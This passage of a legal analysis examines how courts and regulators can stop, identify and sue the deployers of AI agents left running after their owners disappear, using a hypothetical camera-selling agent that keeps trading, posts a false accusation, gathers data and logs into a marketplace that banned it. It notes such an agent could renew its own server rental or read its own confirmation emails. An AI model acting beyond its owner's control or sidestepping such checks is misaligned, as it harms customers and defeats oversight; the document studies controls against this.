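Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who works with Weinstock, has worried about "set it and forget it" agents for some time. In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (2024), he proposed a standard way for agents to wind down after a certain time, number of actions or amount of impact. Agents meant to run indefinitely could face more scrutiny. He also suggested labelling internet traffic from agents. Weinstock compares forgotten agents to stray dogs and would add the equivalent of a collar identifying the owner, so that a bank's website, for example, could refuse an agent without one.

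Desai and Riedl are sceptical of Zittrain's warnings, which include an agent that phones in a bomb threat to help a student through a boring class. They think ordinary software controls already deal with much of the danger. They may well be right about the bomb threat, but a forgotten agent can cause harm just by continuing to do what its owner asked. Their preferred controls could also enforce an expiry date. If the agent's access to its AI model ends after 30 days unless a person renews it, copying the agent to another server does not keep it working.

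The camera agent had an unplanned expiry date because its prepaid rental ran out. A monthly confirmation requirement would probably have stopped it in June 2026. The check must be outside the agent's control, because an agent with a payment card can extend its own rental, and a confirmation email is useless if the agent reads the inbox.

Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm, since customers may have paid for cameras that haven't been shipped. An expired agent should first stop taking new orders, then finish or refund the existing ones and keep its records. If an agent manages something more important, such as a patient's medication, and the deployer doesn't respond, another person should be brought in before anything stops.

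The deployer could name a successor at the start. The successor needs the power to stop the agent and a duty to respond to complaints, but should not inherit liability for past harm, because no sensible person would accept the role on those terms. A one-person company may have no obvious candidate and might have to pay an accountant or a specialised firm. That is probably too much to ask for an agent that sells a few cameras, where an expiry date would be enough.

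Stone and Stone list licences, tags, kill switches and a crime of uncontrolled release as possible measures. Licensing every agent would be too burdensome, and "release" is hard to define for software that was online from the start. Dissolution is easier to identify, and the registrar could require the owner to declare at that point that the company has no agents running, just as an English company must not have traded recently before it applies to be struck off. A false declaration would give victims a simple case against the person who signed it. The declaration would not catch owners who abandon companies without dissolving them, and the expiry date would deal with them better.

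### The camera agent from May to October 2026

Anything the agent did in May before the company ceased to exist was still the company's act. For the rest of months 9 to 14, the most important fact is whether Ana kept access.

If she did, she is the obvious defendant. She could see the sales, take the money and change the instructions, so a court could easily find that she had become the deployer. The listings may still have named the dissolved company, but she should not benefit from that, because only she knew it was gone.

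If she lost access in May, the claim is that she carelessly closed the company while its agent was running. *Wunner* shows that customers can sometimes sue directors personally in tort, but it decided which law applied and did not make careless directors liable for everything. Under Portuguese law, directors are liable for damage they cause directly to third parties if the ordinary requirements of tort are met. Purely financial losses may not meet those requirements, which is a problem for buyers.

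| Harm after the dissolution | Claim against Ana | Practical alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Broken cameras | Strong if she kept access or took the money; otherwise doubtful | Dispute the card payment |
| January accusation, still online | For the company's debt, up to what she received; for more if she knew about the post and left it there | Ask the website to remove it |
| New browsing data | Strong if she could still decide how to use the data; otherwise uncertain | Ask the host to preserve the evidence and block access |
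| Logins to the English marketplace | Fairly strong if she knew about the ban and kept access | Block the account and notify the host |

The developer should pay only if a defect or its own carelessness contributed to the harm. The host should not pay for losses from the months before anyone complained to it. Ana should bear most of the loss, even if she lost access, because in May she was the only person who knew both that the agent was running and that its company was about to disappear. Existing law comes fairly close to that result for the data and the logins, but the buyers may recover only what their card companies refund.

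Her position would be much better if she had tried to stop the agent. If she had emailed the host in June 2026 to ask it to shut down the server, and attached proof that she had owned the company, the email would be strong evidence of reasonable care. If the host ignored it, people who bought from July onwards would have a better complaint against the host than against her.

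## Suing, serving and stopping an agent whose deployer is absent

By December 2026 the server in Virginia has stopped, but the accusation against the Munich dealer is still online. Ana's company has not existed since May, and Ana lives in Brazil. The dealer wants money from her and, more urgently, wants the post removed. That may take two cases, because Ana may no longer be able to delete the post, and the website that carries it may not owe the dealer any money.

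### Courts that stay open after a departure

EU courts normally look at where the defendant lives on the day the claimant files the case, so a later move does not end their jurisdiction. If the dealer had sued Ana's company in Lisbon in April 2026, the case would have survived the company's dissolution, because Portuguese law puts the former members in a dissolved company's place in pending cases. A claimant who hears that a deployer is about to leave therefore has a good reason to file quickly.

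If a deployer moves away before a claim is filed, the claimant can no longer rely on the deployer's former home to establish jurisdiction, but can still rely on where the earlier events took place. The harm to the dealer, for example, still occurred in Germany. American courts take a similar view. In *Steel v. United States* (1987), the Ninth Circuit held that jurisdiction depends on the defendant's connection with the state when the disputed events happened, not when the lawsuit began, so the 300 cameras sold to Californians still count. If Ana had kept the business going from Brazil, private German buyers could also still sue her in Germany, because the EU's consumer rule covers traders outside the EU who direct their business there.

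Finding a court is harder when nobody knows where the defendant lives. In the CJEU's *Hypoteční banka a.s. v Udo Mike Lindner* (2011), a Czech bank wanted about 4.4 million crowns from a German borrower who had left every address the court knew. A lender can sue a consumer only where the consumer lives, so the bank seemed to have no court. The CJEU allowed it to sue at his last known home, unless there was "firm evidence" that he lived outside the EU. It relied partly on a mortgage term requiring him to report a new address. Deployers make no such promise to strangers, so the ruling helps a host with an unpaid bill more than it helps the dealer.

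The CJEU's *G v Cornelius de Visser* (2012) is closer to an agent case. A woman found partly naked photographs of herself on a German website. Letters to the owner's two Dutch addresses came back, the contact person was not in the Dortmund telephone directory, and nobody knew where the server was. The CJEU held that the German court could apply the EU's ordinary tort rule because the German court had no firm evidence that the owner lived outside the EU. The CJEU later applied the same reasoning to a consumer from a non-EU country who had bought a phone on credit in Poland and vanished, according to EAPIL's *CJEU Rules on Jurisdiction against Defendant Previously Domiciled in the EU* (2024). The post criticises the court for ignoring that member states might want their own rules for such defendants.

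Oddly, these cases would let a court in Munich use the EU tort rule if Ana had vanished, but because the dealer knows that she lives in Brazil, the court has to use German national rules. The result is probably the same, since German law also lets victims sue where the harm occurred, and an accusation against a Munich dealer has an obvious connection with Germany.

A claimant cannot sue a company that no longer exists, and the rules for serving a defendant whose address is unknown do not change that. A court will reject the claim, perhaps after the claimant has paid the fees. A claimant can check beforehand whether the company has been dissolved by getting an extract from the commercial register.

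### Getting a name

The website that carries the accusation may have only a username and an email address. The host has a record of who paid for the server, and the payment provider has a record of whose account received the money from the sales. Claimants often need a court order to get this information.

English courts can order a third party to identify a wrongdoer under *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974). In that case, a patent owner knew that someone was importing its product unlawfully, but only the customs authorities knew who. The House of Lords ordered them to disclose the names, because anyone who gets mixed up in another's wrongdoing, however innocently, must help the victim identify the wrongdoer. The English marketplace could seek such an order against a host or payment firm, and since 2022 English courts have been able to let claimants serve these applications abroad.

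The dealer could ask an American court directly for evidence from the host. A federal statute lets people involved in foreign proceedings, including ones they are about to start, seek evidence from a company in the court's district. The order should cover only customer records, because American law generally bars hosts from giving private litigants the contents of stored communications without the customer's consent. The host could therefore identify who rented the server but might have to withhold the agent's messages. Ana might be able to consent as the company's former liquidator, though she has little reason to.

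Banks may resist too. In *Coty v Stadtsparkasse Magdeburg* (2015), a German bank refused to name the customer whose account had received payment for a counterfeit perfume. The CJEU held that banking secrecy cannot give banks an unlimited right to refuse in such cases. The dealer could cite that ruling, but it depended on intellectual property law and so doesn't entitle the dealer to disclosure.

If the deployer's name remains unknown, some courts allow a claim without it. American claimants can sue a "Doe" defendant and ask for early disclosure. English claimants can sue "persons unknown", but *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019) limits this. The UK Supreme Court refused a claim against an unidentified hit-and-run driver because nobody could bring the case to that driver's attention. It contrasted the driver with squatters, who will see papers on the door even if the claimant doesn't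 know their names. A deployer is like the squatters if they still read messages to an account, and more like the driver if they have abandoned it. German courts generally require a named defendant.

A disclosure order may fail to identify the deployer even when the host complies. The host may name a reseller, which rented the server to somebody else, or the customer may have given a false name. The usual sign of a false name is that it matches no company register and the billing address belongs to a mail-forwarding service. The camera agent is an easier case because the host's invoices identify a Lisbon company, and the company's register entry identifies Ana.

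### Serving the papers

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO, which ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had transferred control of the software from their company to the DAO, which the CFTC alleged they did to escape regulation. The CFTC could find no address or officers for the DAO, so it sent the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them on the DAO's discussion forum.

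Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). When no ordinary method of service works, California law lets a court choose one that is "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". Holders of the DAO's voting tokens discussed proposals on the forum before voting, so some of them would probably see the papers there. They evidently did, because they debated the lawsuit on the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond. As an extra precaution, the judge also made the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

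Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) notes that other courts have allowed service by sending a digital token to a defendant's cryptocurrency account, but that it is unclear whether other states would accept service through a chat box.

Service through the Ooki forum worked because people read it, which may not be true of an agent's inbox. If only the camera agent reads the inbox, papers sent there inform nobody, though the agent may well acknowledge them. A lawyer who relies on that acknowledgement could lose the judgment later, when the deployer shows that no person saw the claim. A human login, a withdrawal of money or a new instruction soon after the message arrived would be better evidence that someone saw it. If the records show none of these for months, the claimant should look for another way to serve the deployer.

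Ana's address can be found, so the dealer must serve her by the ordinary route. Germany and Brazil both belong to the Hague convention on serving documents abroad, but Brazil does not accept service from abroad by post, so the Munich court would send the papers, with a Portuguese translation, to Brazil's central authority. This can take many months.

Public notice is the last resort. In *de Visser*, the court in Regensburg put a notice on its board for about a month and assumed that the website's owner had not seen it. The CJEU allowed a default judgment (one against a defendant who does not respond), provided the court was satisfied that the search for him had been diligent and in good faith. Without such a judgment the victim would have no remedy, whereas the owner could still oppose its recognition in another country.

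Such a judgment cannot become a European Enforcement Order, a certificate that lets an uncontested judgment take effect across the EU without further checks. If the claimant skipped an obvious search, such as asking the host for a billing address, the problem may appear only when a foreign court asks for proof of service.

### Stopping the agent and removing the post

An absent deployer is unlikely to obey an order, so the claimant needs one against someone who can shut the agent down. Ooki DAO never defended itself in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542 and take its trading pages offline. He also ordered any company providing it with web hosting or domain registration in the United States, once the company knew of the judgment, to remove the pages the company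 controlled, preserve documents and tell the CFTC about other Ooki sites.

This is a useful model for agents. While the camera agent was running, a court could have ordered the host to copy the server's disk, suspend the agent and report any other servers the same customer rented. The copy should come first because switching off a rented server may erase the logs.

But no host had appeared to oppose the Ooki order. Federal injunctions normally bind outsiders only if they know of the order and act together with the defendant, and a host could argue that merely renting out a server doesn't count as acting together. The order also dealt with web pages, not with the trading software on the blockchain.

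Websites in the United States have a stronger defence. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial court ordered Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court set aside the order against Yelp because a federal statute, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post. The dealer could face the same obstacle even after proving the accusation false. A website can more easily argue that an AI agent's post is someone else's content than the AI's developer can, because the website did not run the agent.

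Courts in the EU can order a host to end an infringement even if the host is not liable for damages, but they have to be careful when the provider is based in another member state. German courts annulled orders blocking pornography platforms established in Cyprus, partly because online providers generally answer to the law of their home country, according to White & Case's *German courts annul internet blocking orders against pornography platforms*. Other member states can make only narrow exceptions, through individual measures. A request to remove one false post fits such an exception better than a general rule on pornography does.

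When a website is out of reach, English courts can order internet providers to block it. In May 2026 the High Court did this to four sites selling fake or unlicensed weight-loss drugs. Such orders had mostly dealt with copyright piracy and counterfeit luxury goods, according to CMS's *Pulling no punches*. The court found that blocking cuts British visits by an average of 98%, D Young & Co report. The judge had seen no lawful products on any of the four sites. Blocking a whole discussion forum because of one post about a camera dealer would be much harder to justify.

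A takedown can also fail to last, because an agent that is still running, or a copy of it on another server, may post the same claim from a new account. Identical wording is the obvious sign of this. The claimant should then target the server instead of each post.

### Orders with worldwide effect

The best-known worldwide order, against Google, arose from a similar pursuit. Equustek, a Canadian company, accused Datalink of copying its networking device. After courts in British Columbia ordered Datalink to stop, Datalink cut its ties with the province and kept selling from an unknown location, according to Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*. Google removed hundreds of pages from its Canadian results, but Datalink moved its sales to new pages.

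The courts then ordered Google, which was not a party to the dispute, to remove Datalink's sites from its search results worldwide. The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017). According to Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect*, a court with power over Google could control its conduct anywhere if that was necessary to make the injunction effective. Google later persuaded a federal court in California to hold the order unenforceable in the United States, but the court in British Columbia refused Google's request to change it.

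The CJEU decided two cases on worldwide removal of online content within ten days in 2019. In *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority wanted Google to remove certain search results about individuals from its search engine worldwide. The court decided that EU law did not require this, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook suffers legal blow in EU court over hate speech*. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove defamatory comments. EUbusiness reports that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law, or from extending the order to identical posts.

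The rulings are compatible because *CNIL* concerned what EU law requires, while *Glawischnig-Piesczek* concerned what it permits. National courts can therefore decide whether an order applies worldwide. Austria's courts left the order against Facebook worldwide, but the Oberster Gerichtshof, the country's supreme court, notes that Facebook did not ask for a limit to Austria until its appeal and did not raise the point again before the supreme court. The outcome is thus weak support for worldwide orders in general. Howard Winkler, a Toronto lawyer quoted by Russell, thinks the Austrian order may prove as unenforceable as the Canadian one.

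Deleting the post at its source would remove it everywhere, so a worldwide order matters only if the website refuses and the dealer turns to a search engine. A Munich court should then probably start with search results in the EU, where most of the dealer's customers are, and go further only if the dealer can show losses elsewhere. A broader order would invite a legal challenge like Google's in California for little benefit.

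### Taking a judgment abroad

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention (HCCH, *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*) requires its parties to enforce one another's civil judgments without re-examining the merits, provided the judgments meet one of its listed conditions. According to HCCH's list of parties, it binds the EU (except Denmark), the UK and a few others, including Ukraine and Uruguay. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Brazil and Canada are not on the list.

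The convention would therefore not help the dealer collect from Ana in Brazil. It would not help much elsewhere either, because it excludes defamation and privacy, so it would not cover the accusation or, probably, the Californian browsing data. It also does not treat interim orders as judgments, though victims often need them while an agent is still running.

Its rule on torts is also narrow, covering a judgment only if it concerns death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the country where the court sits. Most agents cause financial loss. Even if one destroyed a machine in Munich, the defendant could argue that the act occurred at a server in Virginia. A tort judgment can also qualify if, for example, the defendant lived in the court's country when the case began or argued the merits there without objecting to jurisdiction,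 but an absent deployer has usually done neither.

Contract judgments qualify more easily. A judgment from the court of the place of performance qualifies unless the defendant's activities clearly had no "purposeful and substantial connection" with that country, so it again matters who chose the market. The English marketplace should therefore consider suing for breach of its terms of use instead of in tort. If those terms give English courts exclusive jurisdiction, an older Hague convention on such clauses covers the judgment in the UK and the EU.

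To enforce a default judgment, the claimant must also prove that the defendant received notice of the case. A court can refuse enforcement if the notice came too late for the defendant to prepare a defence. Careless service through an agent's inbox could therefore leave the claimant with a judgment that a court will not enforce.

Countries can still enforce a judgment that falls outside the convention under their national law. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice would check, among other things, whether Ana had received proper notice. American courts are stricter about foreign defamation judgments. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, they enforce one only if it meets American standards of free speech or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. A judgment against a website must also be consistent with Section 230.

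The dealer has a much better chance of enforcing the judgment within the EU. Brussels Ia has no exception for defamation, so the dealer could enforce a Munich judgment against money that Ana left in a Lisbon bank. The dealer should look there before spending anything in Brazil.

### Records and identifiers

The dealer needs different records for different steps, and most of them are in the hands of companies that will eventually delete them.

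| Record | What it can prove | How it fails | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing data from the host or payment provider | Who deployed the agent | The customer was a reseller or used a false name | No match in a company register |
| Login and server logs | Which account posted, and whether a person still used it | The host or website deletes them | Gaps in the dates |
| The agent's instructions and memory | What the deployer asked for, and whether the agent repeated the accusation | The host wipes the disk when the rental ends | The host reports no stored data |
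| Agent identifier | That the same agent has returned | Somebody copies or changes it | One identifier active in two places at once |
| Proof of service | That a person knew of the claim | Only software received the papers | Instant replies and no human login |

Agent identifiers are the least developed of these records. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a registry that ties each agent to at least one legal person, with machine-readable rules that software checks as the agent acts. A marketplace could then admit only registered agents and know immediately whom to sue.

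Registration would have saved the dealer some time, but after May 2026 the entry would have led to a dissolved company. Linking the agent registry to the commercial register would be more valuable. If dissolving a company automatically suspended its agents, the camera agent would have stopped in May. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside their framework limit it.

### The Munich dealer from claim to takedown

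The dealer should first save the post, with its address and date, and ask the host in Virginia to preserve whatever remains of the server. The rental ended on 31 October, so the disk may already be gone. The dealer should also send the website a precise notice explaining why the accusation is false. If the website removes the post, the urgent part of the case is over.

At the same time, the dealer should write to Ana. If she still has the account's password, she can delete the post in a minute and may prefer that to a lawsuit. Her reply would also prove that she knew about the post, which would strengthen a personal claim against her if she then left it online.

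If neither responds, the dealer should file in Munich before January 2027 to meet even the strictest reading of the deadline. The claim should name Ana rather than the company and expressly choose German law. Under German rules, the filing date counts even if service in Brazil takes many months, as long as the dealer does not cause the delay. A separate claim should ask for an order against the website.

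The dealer may no longer be able to get a quick interim order. Munich courts generally expect an application within about a month of the claimant learning of the violation and who is behind it. The dealer has known about the post since January, so it will struggle to show that the matter is urgent. It could argue that the month for acting against the website began only when the website refused to act on the notice. If the court disagreed, the dealer would have to wait for an ordinary judgment.

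If the website's operator is in Germany, the court can threaten a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and the post will probably come down. If the operator is elsewhere in the EU, the order can take effect there too, though an interim order made without hearing the operator must normally be served on it before enforcement. If the operator is only in the United States, the dealer probably cannot force it to do anything. Some websites and search engines voluntarily act on court findings that a statement is false, so it would still be worth sending them a judgment against Ana. The accusation would then probably disappear from search results in Germany but stay on the website.
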